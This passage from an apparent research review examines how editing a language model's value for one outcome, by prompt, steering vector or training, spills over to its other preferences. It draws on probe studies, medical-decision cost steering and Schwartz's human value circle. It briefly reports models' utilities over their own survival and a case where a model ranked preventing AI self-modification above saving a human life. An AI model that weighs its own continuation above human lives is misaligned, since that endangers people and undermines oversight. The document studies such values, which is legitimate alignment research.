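validity log-odds = ln( (P₁ + P₂) / (1 − P₁ − P₂) )

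(The paper calls the second one "utility", meaning the ability to produce a usable answer, which has nothing to do with utilities in the sense used here.)

Suppose a model gives the horse a probability of 0.60, the kayak 0.30, and anything else 0.10. After heavy steering, the model mostly produces nonsense, and the probabilities become 0.20, 0.10 and 0.70. The horse's probability has fallen by two-thirds, but the preference log-odds of horse over kayak are still ln 2, or 0.69. The validity log-odds, which compare naming either option with anything else, have dropped from 2.20 to −0.85. Counting only how often the model names the horse would therefore make its value appear to have fallen sharply.

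Even the preference log-odds aren't wholly safe. The paper models them as

(α·m + β) · D(m) + b

where m is the strength of the push, α is how well the push lines up with the preference, β is the preference the model started with, b is a constant offset, and D(m) is a decay factor between 0 and 1 that falls as the activations leave their normal range. Consider a pair that the edit has nothing to do with, so α is 0, and let β be 1 and b be 0. As D falls from 1 to 0.5, the log-odds fall from 1 to 0.5, and the model picks the better option 62% of the time instead of 73%. Untouched preferences thus fade toward indifference, which looks very much like the shrinkage that the good-bad account predicts.

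The formula fits the measured curves closely in two models of 7 and 9 billion parameters (R² above 0.95 in most settings). It fits edits to the model's weights about as well as steering, so the warning applies to both. Because the curve has as many as nine adjustable numbers, the close fit is better evidence that the formula describes the curves than that it explains them. A spillover study should use the weakest push that moves the target by the intended amount, and settle on that strength before looking at other outcomes.

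### How far utilities move without an edit

Utilities also shift with the task the model is doing, and *LLMs Contain Multitudes* measured by how much. It fitted utilities for 50 outcomes in five models, from Llama-3.1-8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6, under five contexts: a plain question, a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay and a vlog script. One line before the options and one after set up the task, and the model could reason for up to 768 tokens before choosing. Each model answered every pair ten times in each order in each context, for a total of 122,500 answers per model. The study did not edit the models or tell them to adopt a persona.

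The overall order of the outcomes changed little between contexts, with an average rank correlation of 0.96. But individual outcomes moved by an average of 2.5 places out of 50, and 60.8% changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts. World events such as nuclear war were the most stable. Outcomes involving animals, human lives and the model's own survival, which people most want to edit, moved more. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death for six of seven world regions when writing a school essay, for two when writing a vlog script, and for none in the other contexts.

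The paper also tracks an exchange rate, defined as the ratio of two outcomes' utilities measured from "no change", whereas Mazeika's exchange rates compare quantities of goods. For the median pair, the largest of the five ratios was 2.47 times the smallest. Some of that gap would appear even if context had no effect, because the estimates are noisy, and two contexts typically differed by a factor of only 1.55. Ratios also become very large when the denominator is near zero, which probably explains why one pair in twenty shifted by a factor of more than 155 in Mistral Small 4. When Qwen3-30B had to answer immediately without reasoning, its median shift fell from well over 2 times to 1.36 times. The lower figure is the fairer comparison for studies that ask for a single letter.

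Context effects are systematic, so asking more questions won't average them out. In a companion test that ranked 15 countries, changing the context significantly altered Llama-3.3-70B's choices in 37% of comparisons. Rewording the prompt did so in 10%, and changing the sampling temperature did so in 5%, the rate expected from chance alone.

Spillover measured in one fixed context therefore has to exceed the difference between two repeated measurements in that context, which may be quite small. To count as a change in what the model values generally, it also has to exceed the differences between contexts, or at least appear in the same direction in all of them. Spillover from a prompt edit must always meet this second standard, because adding a sentence about horses also changes the context.

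### A test that could separate the accounts

In a decisive experiment, researchers would choose about 50 outcomes and write down two predictions for each in advance. S is the change that the semantic account predicts, which is the target's change multiplied by the outcome's similarity to the target. T is the change that the structural account predicts. If the target is a horse and its value rises by 1.0, a pony might have S = 0.8 and T = 0. Ticket K, which gives a 50% chance of winning a horse but doesn't mention horses, might have S = 0.1 and T = 0.5.

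The similarity scores should come from a separate model, so that the edited model's values don't affect them. Gilg and colleagues used a separate text encoder to test how well a task's content alone could predict preferences. But the encoder's output also distinguished harmful tasks from harmless ones, so even a separate model's similarity scores may partly reflect how good or bad the outcomes are.

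Next, they measure all the utilities twice, in at least two contexts and with both option orders. They edit the target, confirm that it has moved by about the intended amount, and check that the model still gives valid answers. Then they re-measure using only pairs that leave out the target and played no part in the edit. These pairs should be the same before and after the edit. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* takes a similar precaution when it compares models. It draws 1,000 random resamples of the outcomes, gives every model the same resampled pairs, and refits each time, so that chance in the choice of pairs affects all the models equally.

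The last step is a regression, which estimates how much each prediction contributes when the others are held constant:

Δⱼ = β₀ + β₁Sⱼ + β₂Tⱼ + β₃μⱼ + error

Here Δⱼ is the change in outcome j and μⱼ is its utility before the edit. If structure explains everything, β₂ should be close to 1 and β₁ close to 0, and the reverse if similarity does. The constant β₀ absorbs any shift in the zero point, and β₃ absorbs any stretching of the scale, whether it arises as the good-bad account predicts or from noise. If the same noisy measurement supplies both μⱼ and the starting point for Δⱼ, an outcome measured too high by chance will seem to fall after the edit, and β₃ will be negative even without a real change. Using one of the two baseline measurements for μⱼ and the other for Δⱼ avoids this.

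The regression needs to include both S and T because they are usually correlated. For example, a horse lottery usually mentions horses. Suppose the two predictions have a correlation of 0.6 across the outcomes and the same spread, and only structure matters. A regression on similarity alone would give similarity a coefficient of 0.6, and researchers would wrongly report a semantic effect. If the correlation is close to 1, no regression can separate the two, so the outcomes need to include cases like ticket K. Testing the persona account would require another column, containing the changes expected if the model took on a particular character.

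With 20 answers for each of 48 opponents, and assuming the pairs are all fairly evenly matched, the standard error on the change in one outcome's utility is about 0.06, in units where the formula's denominator is 1. The test could clearly detect a predicted gain of 0.5 in a lottery ticket's utility. A predicted gain of 0.1 would be less than two standard errors from zero, so detecting it would take many such tickets. Reading the model's answer probabilities directly, where possible, removes the sampling error.

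Two controls are essential. The first is a push of the same size in a random direction, which shows what disturbance alone does. This is a weak control, because most random pushes have little effect on a model with thousands of activations. Gilg and colleagues found that a random direction had no effect on choices. The second and better control is to edit an unrelated target, such as cloud storage, with the same method and strength. Only the part of the pony's change that occurs with the horse edit and not with the storage edit is evidence about horses. Repeating the test for about twenty targets gives a table of edits and outcomes. Researchers can then subtract the row and column averages to correct for outcomes that move whatever the edit.

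### What a result would show about representation

If only the target's value changes, the model may store its values separately, or the edit may have affected only the wording used in training. Training on "You receive a horse", for example, could attach the new value to those four words, so the test should include paraphrases such as "Someone gives you a horse". If the values of the paraphrases don't change, the experiment has only changed the model's response to a phrase and provides little evidence about its values.

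A large β₁ means that the edit has more effect on outcomes that are more similar to the edited one. If the edit was made by training, this pattern may be better evidence about training than about how the model worked beforehand, because overlapping activations alone could produce it, even if the model had never linked the values of the two outcomes.

A β₂ close to 1 would be more informative. To value ticket K at half the new worth of a horse, the model has to combine a probability with a value it has only just acquired, so it can't have memorised the answer from its original training text. But a model with 768 tokens to think could work this out in writing, from the premises that it likes horses and that K might win one. Requiring an immediate answer tests whether the calculation happens without written reasoning, but it wouldn't show where in the model it happens.

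Steering raises a separate difficulty, because different vectors can have the same effect. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) explains why. Near the model's normal range, adding a steering vector v changes the output by roughly J·v, where J is a matrix that describes how sensitive the output is to each activation. Any vector that J maps to zero can be added to v without changing J·v, so infinitely many vectors have roughly the same effect. In the paper's experiments on Llama-3.1-8B, two sentiment vectors found by different methods had a cosine similarity of −0.54, but their outputs differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. The experiments are weaker evidence than the mathematics, since two vectors that both did very little would also produce similar outputs. Still, successful steering doesn't show that the model itself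 uses that particular direction to represent value.

An edit can also create a pattern that wasn't there. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) showed that common ways of altering activations push them into states the model doesn't normally reach. Some of these changes are harmless because they don't affect what later layers compute. Others can switch on *hidden pathways*, computations that ordinary text never triggers, and the model may then give the expected answer for the wrong reason.

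Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how easily such an artefact could fool a researcher. They planted pathways in four language models that stayed inactive on every test prompt, then tried to change the models' answers by altering activations. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", they used a method that searches for the most effective direction, and 81% to 100% of its successes came mainly through the planted pathways, excluding one type of pathway designed to be especially hard to spot. Checking whether the altered activations looked normal did not help, because two standard measures of distance from normal were worse than guessing at identifying these false successes on that task.

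Planted pathways show what can go wrong, but not how often. In the original GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on individual units behaving abnormally in later layers. The figure was about 30% in one stress test on Qwen2.5-7B, but that test, which barred the search from using the direction that really carried the information, was more contrived than ordinary steering. Liu and Chen's check is still worth using. It reruns the altered model while holding later units within the range they show on normal text, and measures how much of the effect survives. Spillover that disappeared under this check would probably be a product of the steering. The check can miss pathways in which each unit stays within its usual range.

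Training can also create patterns, for instance by teaching a rule about animals to a model that had none. The best protection is to look for the pattern before editing. Utilities already vary across contexts and persona prompts, so researchers can check whether the utilities of the horse and the pony rise and fall together in the unedited model. If they do, and editing the horse's utility also moves the pony's, the edit probably exposed an existing link. If they vary independently before the edit and together afterwards, the edit probably created the link.

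## What happens when a prompt or a steering vector changes the value of one task?

The experiment by Gilg and colleagues comes closest to this design. They raised or lowered the value of particular tasks, by prompt and by steering, and recorded what happened to many others. This gave them much of the data that a spillover study needs, but they didn't analyse it for spillover because their aim was to find out whether a model has an internal representation of how much it likes an option.

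### What the models liked before any edit

The outcomes were 6,000 requests that a user might send to a chatbot. Some came from real ChatGPT conversations, and others from collections of everyday instructions, competition mathematics, harmful requests and prompts that set a model's values against each other. The group tested Google's Gemma-3-27B and Alibaba's Qwen-3.5-122B. In each trial, the model saw two tasks, named the one it chose and then did it, so its choice had a small but real consequence.

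*Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an earlier online write-up of the project, covers a pool of 10,000 tasks. Gemma liked mathematics and fiction best and avoided harmful requests. Utilities from three repeat runs correlated at 0.94 with the original ones, so ordinary noise can't explain a much lower correlation after an edit.

The probe read Gemma's activations at the token that ends the user's message, with only one task in the prompt. On tasks it had not seen, its predictions correlated at 0.87 with the fitted utilities. When the researchers sorted the tasks into 14 topics, trained the probe on 13 and tested it on the remaining one, the correlation was 0.83. For Qwen, the correlations were 0.94 and 0.87.

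To test how well similarity of meaning predicts utilities, the group trained a second probe on the output of a text encoder, which turns texts into lists of numbers that are similar when the texts have similar meanings. This probe did less well than the ones trained on the models' own activations, and it fell further behind on unseen topics. The gap depended on the encoder. A tiny encoder in the earlier write-up scored only 0.35 across topics, and a reader objected that it was too weak for a fair comparison. A much larger one then did almost as well as a probe on Gemma's base model, which had scored 0.63. Meaning alone may therefore account for a little under 40% of the variance in Gemma's utilities, compared with about two-thirds for Gemma's own activations.

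That is a fair amount, but it concerns unedited values. A model could assign similar values to similar tasks even if one of those values can be changed without changing the others.

### "You adore cheese"

The simplest edits were prompts such as "you adore cheese" and "you hate cheese". According to the earlier write-up, the researchers used one positive and one negative prompt for each of eight subjects, including cats, gardening and rainy weather. They wrote six tasks about each subject. They called a task *targeted* if it matched the prompt's subject and *off-target* otherwise. For every task, they recorded the changes in how often Gemma chose it and in the probe's score.

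On targeted tasks the two changes correlated at 0.95, so the probe followed the edit closely. Across all tasks the correlation was 0.65, so the off-target tasks must also have changed on at least one of the two measures. Tasks that stayed at zero would not have lowered the correlation, because half the prompts were positive and half negative, and the targeted changes should average out near zero. If the off-target changes on the two measures were unrelated, they contributed nearly half as much variance as the targeted changes did. If each prompt was tried on all 48 tasks, there were seven off-target tasks for every targeted one, which would make the typical off-target change about a quarter the size of the typical targeted one, including noise.

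This is only a rough estimate, because Gilg and colleagues give no average change for off-target tasks. They plot these tasks as a single grey cloud near the line where the probe and the choices agree, without sorting them by similarity to the target, so the plot doesn't distinguish a task about wine from one about prime numbers. Part of the movement could also come from using choice rates, because the rates for other tasks fall whenever the target's rate rises.

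One result in the earlier write-up could indicate very large spillover. The researchers repeated all the comparisons under each prompt and fitted new utilities, which correlated at only 0.11 with the old ones. If six of the 48 tasks had moved by the same amount and the rest had stayed where they were, those six would have had to move by more than 25 times the original spread to bring the correlation down that far. So either many off-target tasks changed rank, or the tasks were nearly equal in value to begin with and there was little ranking to preserve. The second explanation is plausible for harmless requests about cats and cooking. Deciding between the two would require separate figures for targeted and off-target tasks.

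If the prompt "you adore cheese" reordered all of the model's preferences, the persona account would be the natural explanation, because a sentence in that form describes who the model is as well as what it likes.

### A mathematics problem about cheese

A harder set of prompts put two preferences in conflict. In the first version, the model read "you hate cheese" and then had to weigh a task of an unrelated type that involved cheese, such as a mathematics problem. In the second version, each prompt gave the model both preferences. For example, one prompt had it love cheese and find mathematics tedious, and another had the reverse. This version covered 24 pairings of a subject with a type of task. Changes in the probe's score correlated with changes in the model's choices at 0.86 in the first version and 0.88 in the second.

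These results suggest that a task's value has one part for its subject and another for its type, and that a prompt can change one of them. According to the earlier write-up, the old utilities predicted the new ones fairly well here, probably because Gemma still liked mathematics.

The design could distinguish the semantic account from a structural one in which the tasks share a cheese factor. If the prompt lowers a cheese factor on which both tasks depend equally, the value of the mathematics problem that mentions cheese should fall as much as the value of an essay about cheese. If the change scales with similarity, the problem's value should fall less, because the problem is mostly about mathematics. Correlations can't distinguish the two accounts, because they would be just as high if the value of every mathematics problem had changed half as much. Distinguishing them requires the average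 fall in value for each kind of task, along with the change for mathematics problems that don't mention cheese.

### One sentence in ten

The most precise prompt edit changed one sentence of a ten-sentence biography. One version ended with an interest ("You are fascinated by TED talks on AI") and the other with the matching dislike. The researchers compared the probe's scores for 50 tasks under the two versions. On Gemma, they tested 20 target interests with two base characters, and the target task ranked first in 36 of the 40 comparisons, compared with about one expected by chance. On Qwen, it ranked first in 26 of 28, and both misses involved the same mathematics task.

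The ranking is based on the probe, not on the model's choices. Across all tasks and conditions, changes measured by the probe correlated with changes in choice at about 0.62 in both models, so the two can differ considerably for any one task. Ranking first also shows only that the target moved more than the other tasks. A target that moved by 1.0 would still rank first if the other 49 tasks had each moved by 0.9.

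The four misses on Gemma are the only direct sign that similarity plays a role. The earlier write-up reports that in each miss, the target came second, behind a similar task. We would expect this under the semantic account, but four cases are few, and nobody has reported whether the tasks in third, fourth and fifth place were similar too. This would be easy to check because the group already had a text encoder, which could score each of the 49 other tasks for similarity to the target. Those scores could then be compared with the changes.

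### Pushing on one task's tokens

Gilg and colleagues steered Gemma by adding the probe's direction at layer 23 of 62, and tested this on 150 pairs of tasks, each in both orders. When they pushed one task up and the other down, the chance that Gemma chose a given task ranged from about 1% at the strongest downward push to about 99% at the strongest upward push. The strongest push was 6% of the activations' usual size.

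The earlier write-up found a shift of only about 17 percentage points, on pairs where the model was undecided. Much of the difference is probably due to which layer was steered. The probe is most accurate at predicting preferences around layer 32, but steering works only between about layers 17 and 26. The researchers chose layer 23 using a separate set of 50 pairs, though 38 of the 150 test pairs shared a task with that set. They also set the 6% limit after seeing the results. Neither the overlap nor the late choice of limit is likely to explain an effect this large.

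Pushing on just one task had about half the effect. Among harmless tasks, lowering one worked far better than raising one, so equal pushes along the direction don't produce equal changes in utility. This asymmetry disappeared when at least one task was harmful. The group's explanation is that Gemma already likes most harmless tasks, and another result supports it. When a prompt told Gemma to play a cruel character, who presumably doesn't start out liking harmless tasks, it chose the steered task more than 70% of the time after the same upward push, compared with about 50% for the default character. Lowering the target is therefore a better way to measure spillover among harmless tasks than raising it.

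The random-direction control had no average effect, but it could have flipped some choices one way and some the other. Another of the group's tests counted flips either way after removing one direction from the activations at every token. Removing a random direction changed between 4% and 25% of choices, while removing the preference direction changed only 1% or 2%. So the preference direction is enough to change Gemma's choices but isn't necessary for them, and the model must be able to get the same information from elsewhere.

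The group also looked for where the model turns values into a choice. They copied the activations at the token that ends the user's message into a second prompt with the same two tasks in the opposite order. In a test on 200 such prompts, this flipped Gemma's choice 84% of the time. When the second prompt contained two unrelated tasks, it still flipped the choice 31% of the time, so part of what the token encodes is which position to pick. The copying worked at layers 28 to 34, after the layers where steering works. Edits at these later layers change a decision without changing the value of any task, and could easily be mistaken for edits to a value.

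None of the steering results carried over to Qwen, so the evidence that this method can edit a value comes from one model, Gemma. The probe predicted Qwen's preferences slightly better than Gemma's (0.95 compared with 0.87 at the layers in question), yet the strongest steering moved Qwen's choices by 6 percentage points, compared with 94 on Gemma. Pushes up to 40 times as strong did little more. The test used only ten pairs, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain, but the steering plainly didn't work. Qwen is a *mixture-of-experts* model, which sends each token through a few of many specialised sub-networks, and earlier research has found such models harder to steer with a single direction.

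### The missing third task

A choice between two tasks can't show which one changed in value, so it can also hide spillover. Suppose Gemma is equally likely to choose writing a sonnet or writing a limerick, and steering on the sonnet's tokens raises its value relative to the limerick's by 1. The sonnet may have gained 1 while the limerick stayed the same, or the sonnet may have gained 1.5 and the limerick 0.5 because both are poems. The choice would look the same in both cases, even though the second involves a good deal of spillover.

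A third task would help show whether steering one task also changes the value of similar tasks. A researcher could put a sonnet, a limerick and a tax form in one prompt, steer only the sonnet's tokens, and ask the model to choose between the limerick and the tax form. If the model chooses the limerick more often than it does without steering, value has spread to the similar task. If the choice doesn't change, steering affected either the sonnet alone or the other two tasks equally, and adding a fourth and fifth task would help distinguish these possibilities. Gilg and colleagues report no such comparison, so their steering results show that one task's value can be moved relative to another's, but not whether the change spreads to related tasks.

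The researchers' existing data could still offer some evidence on whether value spreads by similarity. If it does, steering one task should affect choices less when the two tasks in a pair are similar, because the second task's value moves along with the first. Steering a single task moved choices by about the same amount whether both tasks were harmless, both harmful or one of each, which counts slightly against spillover between harmful tasks. But harmfulness is a crude measure of similarity, and comparing pairs by topic or by encoder score would be a better test.

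### One direction for many characters

The same group asked whether a model uses the same direction when it plays different characters, which bears on the persona account. They gave Gemma six personas, including a mathematician, a slacker and a cruel man called Damien Kross, and fitted utilities for each. Then they tested the probe they had trained on the default assistant.

The probe predicted every persona's utilities better than the assistant's own utilities did. Kross's utilities correlated at −0.15 with the assistant's utilities and at +0.24 with the probe's predictions. The +0.24 result is fragile, since the same test gave −0.16 for Kross in the earlier write-up. Steering gave more consistent results. Averaged over the six personas, pushing one task up and the other down along the assistant's direction raised the choice rate from about 5% to about 95%.

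Probes trained on one persona also predicted other personas' utilities, with an average correlation of about 0.44, even though the probes' directions had an average cosine similarity of only 0.09. This is another case of dissimilar directions making somewhat similar predictions.

Although trained only on choices between tasks, the probe also separated true statements from false ones, by 1.9 standard deviations on Gemma and 1.3 on Qwen. When the researchers told Gemma to be a compulsive liar, the gap reversed. This fits the general good-bad account, but the biography edits suggest that a prompt can change where one task falls on such a dimension without changing the dimension itself.

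The slacker persona's prompt is entirely about avoiding effort and never mentions harm, but its three least preferred tasks were all harmful requests, as were the default assistant's. At least at the bottom of the ranking, a strong instruction about one value left an unrelated one in place. Three tasks are weak evidence, though, and the group chose these personas to differ widely, so their prompts are poor examples of targeted edits.

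Training a character into the model gave mixed results. On Llama-3.1-8B, a probe from the ordinary chat model predicted the preferences of eleven trained characters better than the chat model's own utilities did. When the group trained Qwen to be a sadist, the original model's probe had a correlation of −0.10 with the sadist's utilities, and a probe trained on the sadist had a correlation of +0.05 with the original model's utilities. Training may therefore create preferences that a probe trained beforehand can't predict, which would make it hard to detect spillover with such a probe.

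### Changing what a mistake costs

Values can also be costs, and a prompt can state a cost exactly. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, studied four models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, on medical diagnosis. For each patient the model could diagnose an illness, rule it out or defer. The researchers also asked, separately, how likely the illness was. If p is that probability, the three options have the expected costs

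diagnose: (1 − p) · c_FP
rule out: p · c_FN
defer: c_defer

where c_FP is the cost of a false alarm, c_FN the cost of a missed illness and c_defer the cost of deferring. With p = 0.3 and costs of 1, 4 and 0.5, the expected costs are 0.7, 1.2 and 0.5, so a consistent chooser defers. The researchers worked backwards from many such decisions to the costs that best explained them. Choices fix only the ratios between costs, so they reported c_FN/c_FP and c_defer/c_FP.

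The steering prompts stated all three costs together, so the study can't show whether changing one cost moves the others. A prompt that doubled only the cost of a missed illness would test this, since it should double the first ratio and leave the second unchanged. With the prompts used, both ratios usually moved in the requested direction, but sometimes too little or too far, and a minority moved the wrong way, more often for missed illnesses than for deferral.

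The closest result to spillover came when Yamin and colleagues added a line to the prompt giving the probability that the patient was ill. The line wasn't about costs, so it should change a model's beliefs at most. In one version the number was the model's own earlier estimate, so it gave no new information. Yet the models became more decisive. Some that had deferred almost every time, as if deferring had no cost, now behaved as if its cost were much higher.

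To check that the costs had changed, the researchers predicted how much the added probability would improve each model's decisions. The predictions correlated with the actual improvement at −0.26 when they held the costs fixed and at 0.75 when they let the costs change. The second correlation is partly circular, because the researchers estimated the new costs from the same decisions whose results they were predicting. The failure of the fixed-cost predictions is better evidence that the costs changed.

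The model's answers may have changed without any change in its values. The prompt asked "Can you make a decision", and the researchers counted a "no" as deferring. A model that has just read a probability may treat it as enough to answer "yes", without weighing the cost of deferral any differently. In their test of stated costs, the question began "Given this loss function", which ties the answer more closely to the costs. Using that wording throughout and changing one cost at a time would directly test whether an instruction about one outcome affects the others.

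## Does changing one broad value move the values that people hold alongside it?

Psychologists have mapped which broad values, such as benevolence or power, people tend to hold together. If a language model's values follow the same map, raising one should raise its neighbours and lower the values opposite it. No theory makes such a prediction for a narrow outcome like an essay about cheese.

### Schwartz's circle

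The psychologist Shalom Schwartz proposed in 1992 that people in all societies recognise ten basic values. He defined a value as a goal that guides someone across many situations, and he arranged the ten in a circle so that values with similar motives sit next to each other. In order, they are universalism (concern for all people and for nature), benevolence (care for people close to oneself), conformity, tradition, security, power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation and self-direction, which is next to universalism.

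Neighbouring values on the circle serve compatible motives. Benevolence and universalism, for example, are neighbours because both put other people's welfare first. Values on opposite sides conflict, along two main axes. *Self-transcendence* (universalism and benevolence) opposes *self-enhancement* (power and achievement), and *openness to change* (self-direction and stimulation) opposes *conservation* (security, conformity and tradition). Values a quarter-turn apart, such as benevolence and stimulation, should be largely unrelated.

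This is a structural account with two shared factors, one for each axis. In its simplest form, raising one value by 1.0 changes another value at angle θ from it by cos θ. A value 18° away rises by 0.95, a value 90° away does not change, and the value directly opposite falls by 1.0.

The evidence for the circle comes mostly from surveys of more than 200 samples in over 70 countries, in which people rate how important dozens of values are to them. Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012), in *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, later divided the ten values into 19 narrower ones, splitting benevolence, for example, into caring and dependability. They tested the new set on 6,059 people in ten countries, and the values largely fell in the predicted order. They treat the circle as a continuum, like a colour wheel, so the boundaries between values are partly a matter of convenience.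 Schwartz (2022) still describes the conflicts along both axes as something people everywhere experience.

People's values are less closely linked than a diagram suggests. *Value Faces* (2026), which measured the values that people displayed in conversation, reports an average correlation of 0.26 between neighbouring values and −0.17 between opposite ones. At 0.26, one value accounts for only about 7% of the variation in its neighbour. These correlations also can't show what happens to the other values when something changes one of them.

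### Changing people's values

*Changing, Priming, and Acting on Values* (Maio, Pakizeh and colleagues, 2009) reports a direct test of this. The researchers asked 175 students at Cardiff University to rank 16 values, four from each of the circle's four groups, and later excluded nine students who had become suspicious. A control group then did a memory exercise. The other students saw a made-up "average ranking" by fellow students, with the values from one of the circle's four groups in the top four places. They read an explanation of what kind of people hold those values and wrote one of their own.

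Finally, everyone ranked 16 other values, again four from each group. A student who had read that others prized loyalty, equality, helpfulness and a world at peace now ranked values such as forgiveness, social justice, wealth and authority. Any change in these rankings is spillover, because the experimenters had never mentioned these values. The table gives the average change in rank, with positive numbers for values that became more important.

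| Group promoted | Self-transcendence | Self-enhancement | Openness | Conservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | +2.34 | −2.60 | −0.13 | +0.38 |
| Self-enhancement | −2.49 | +2.33 | +0.12 | −0.31 |
| Openness | −0.30 | −0.49 | +2.40 | −1.76 |
| Conservation | +0.21 | −0.59 | −2.17 | +2.74 |
| None (control) | −0.06 | −0.25 | +0.18 | +0.05 |

In every row, the promoted group's other values rose by more than two places, the opposite group fell by about two, and the two groups at right angles hardly differed from the control. This pattern closely matches the circle.

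Rankings force some values down when others go up, as the researchers acknowledge. If four values each rise by 2.34 places, the other twelve must fall by 0.78 places on average. But that fall would normally be spread over all three remaining groups, and here nearly all of it was in the opposite group. A student who copied the fake rankings would have had no reason to single out that group either, because those rankings gave it an average rank of 10.5 and the two unrelated groups 10 and 11.

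The semantic account can explain why social justice rose after equality did, because the two are close in meaning. It explains less well why wealth and authority fell, since it predicts that they would stay the same or rise slightly. The persona account explains the fall better. The students had read a description of the kind of person who holds the promoted values, and someone trying to resemble that person would also care less about wealth. The experiment therefore supports a link between opposite values, but it doesn't show whether the link comes from motives or from an imagined character.

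The same researchers also tested the effect of merely bringing values to mind. In one experiment, 112 students memorised words for achievement, words for benevolence or the names of foods. They then did a word search, and the experimenter asked them to volunteer for unpaid research. Students who had memorised achievement words found more words than the control group and volunteered less time. Those who had memorised benevolence words volunteered more time and found somewhat fewer words, though the difference in words found was just short of statistical significance. Similar priming experiments have often failed to replicate, so the ranking experiment is stronger evidence.

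### Is the circle only a map of meanings?

Opposite values might affect each other because people know what the words mean. Someone who has just rated "obedient" as very important might rate "independent" lower to seem consistent, without considering what motivates them. Pakizeh, Gebauer and Maio (2007), in *Basic human values*, tried to separate this explanation from one based on motives by timing people's answers.

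Researchers showed students two values in a row and timed how long they took to rate the second. Students answered faster when the two values were close together or opposite on the circle than when they were unrelated. A second group, asked which of two values mattered more to them, took longest when the values were close, presumably because similar values are hard to rank.

In a third experiment, 48 students also rated how related the two values in each pair were in meaning, on a scale from 0 to 3. Students answered faster when the meanings were related. But holding these ratings constant shrank the coefficient for the curved effect of distance on the circle by only about 8%, from −103 to −95. By this measure, people's links between values include something beyond similarity of meaning.

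The conclusion is less secure than it sounds. A four-point rating measures meaning only roughly, so controlling for it removes only part of the influence of meaning. All the students also saw the same twenty or so pairs, so a few unusual pairs could have produced much of the curve. Reaction times also show which values people associate, not whether changing one would change another. Still, the design is a good model for work on language models, where researchers seldom measure similarity of meaning separately.

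### Directions for twenty values

In *Steering Geometry*, Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) tested whether the circle appears inside language models. They used 20 values spaced 18° apart: the 19 refined values plus one for objectivity. For each value, they collected questions with two answers, one that expresses the value and one that is neutral about it. In an invented example for benevolence, the question might be whether a city should pay for night shelters. The benevolent answer is that nobody should have to sleep in the cold, and the neutral answer is that such projects tend to run over budget.

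The full set has 26,428 examples, all but 911 of them from a collection of real arguments that crowdworkers had labelled with the values behind them. People wrote the answers that express a value, and a language model wrote the neutral ones. The researchers then used seven methods to find a direction for each value from 200 examples.

Four of the methods start from differences between activations. *Contrastive Activation Addition* (CAA) is the difference-of-averages method, applied here to the value's answers and the neutral ones. SAS does much the same, but first passes the activations through a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rewrites them as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. SphericalSteer rotates the activations toward the CAA direction instead of adding that direction to them, and ODESteer moves them in many small steps toward the region where the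 value's answers lie.

The other three methods start from the model's output. OPT and BiPO adjust a vector until adding it makes the model more likely to give answers that express the value. COLD-Steer estimates how one step of training toward those answers would shift the activations.

To compare the directions with the circle, the researchers subtracted the average of all 20 from each one and computed the cosine similarity of all 190 pairs. The circle predicts a similarity of cos(18° × k) for two values k steps apart. For example, caring benevolence and universal concern for others are one step apart (0.95), while caring benevolence and dominance over people are ten steps apart (−1). In the table, "match" is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual similarities. The table also gives each method's gain on its target, which is how many percentage points more often the steered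 model picked the value's answer over the neutral one.

| Method | Starts from | Match, Qwen3.5-9B | Gain, Qwen3.5-9B | Match, Llama-3.1-8B | Gain, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAS | differences | 0.51 | 10.0 | 0.42 | 19.9 |
| CAA | differences | 0.46 | 11.7 | 0.50 | 17.6 |
| SphericalSteer | differences | 0.40 | 9.4 | 0.49 | 17.6 |
| ODESteer | differences | 0.27 | 9.7 | 0.31 | 6.6 |
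| BiPO | outputs | 0.12 | 8.9 | 0.11 | 6.3 |
| OPT | outputs | 0.11 | 9.6 | −0.05 | 6.0 |
| COLD-Steer | outputs | 0.03 | 5.5 | −0.04 | 7.5 |

The two families of methods gave clearly different results. On Qwen, OPT and SphericalSteer moved their targets by almost the same amount, but only SphericalSteer's directions resembled the circle. We would expect this if many vectors can produce the same answer, as Venkatesh and Kurapath argued. An optimised vector only has to change the output, so it need not match the way the model normally distinguishes one value from another.

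Even the best match, 0.51, leaves most of the pattern unexplained. The p-value, below 10⁻¹³, is too low because the test treats the 190 pairs as independent, although each direction appears in 19 of them. The replications are more convincing. CAA's match on Qwen was 0.44 with 200 fresh examples per value, and 0.46 with every question and answer paraphrased. CAA's match also rose steadily with model size within the Qwen3.5 family, from 0.25 at 0.8 billion parameters to 0.46 at 9 billion.

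### How much of the match is similarity of meaning?

Without steering, the raw activations already had a match of 0.22 on Qwen and 0.24 on Llama. Arguments about caring for friends and about caring for strangers use similar words and come up in similar debates, so some resemblance between their activations is unsurprising.

The labels also overlap. An argument for night shelters can be labelled as both caring and universal concern, so the same text may help define both directions. When Abootorabi and colleagues favoured examples with a single label, so that these made up about half of the set, SAS's match on Qwen dropped from 0.51 to 0.31 and CAA's from 0.46 to 0.32. On Llama, CAA's dropped only from 0.50 to 0.43. The match for raw activations fell by nearly half on both models, so part of the drop may come from the change of examples, but the gap between the two families of methods remained.

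The study lacks the control that Pakizeh and colleagues used, a separate measure of how similar the values are in meaning. Neighbours on the circle tend to be similar in both meaning and motive, so the semantic and structural accounts both predict that neighbouring directions will be alike. The accounts differ on opposite values, such as "obey the rules" and "make your own rules", which share a subject but have different motives. If similarity of subject drove the result, opposite values might look more alike than unrelated ones, whereas the circle predicts that they will look less alike.

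Subtracting the average direction makes this harder to judge, because some pairs must then have negative similarity even if all 20 original directions pointed roughly the same way. A negative similarity between benevolence and power means that they are less alike than the typical pair, and doesn't show that their original directions were opposite.

### Steering one value and measuring the other nineteen

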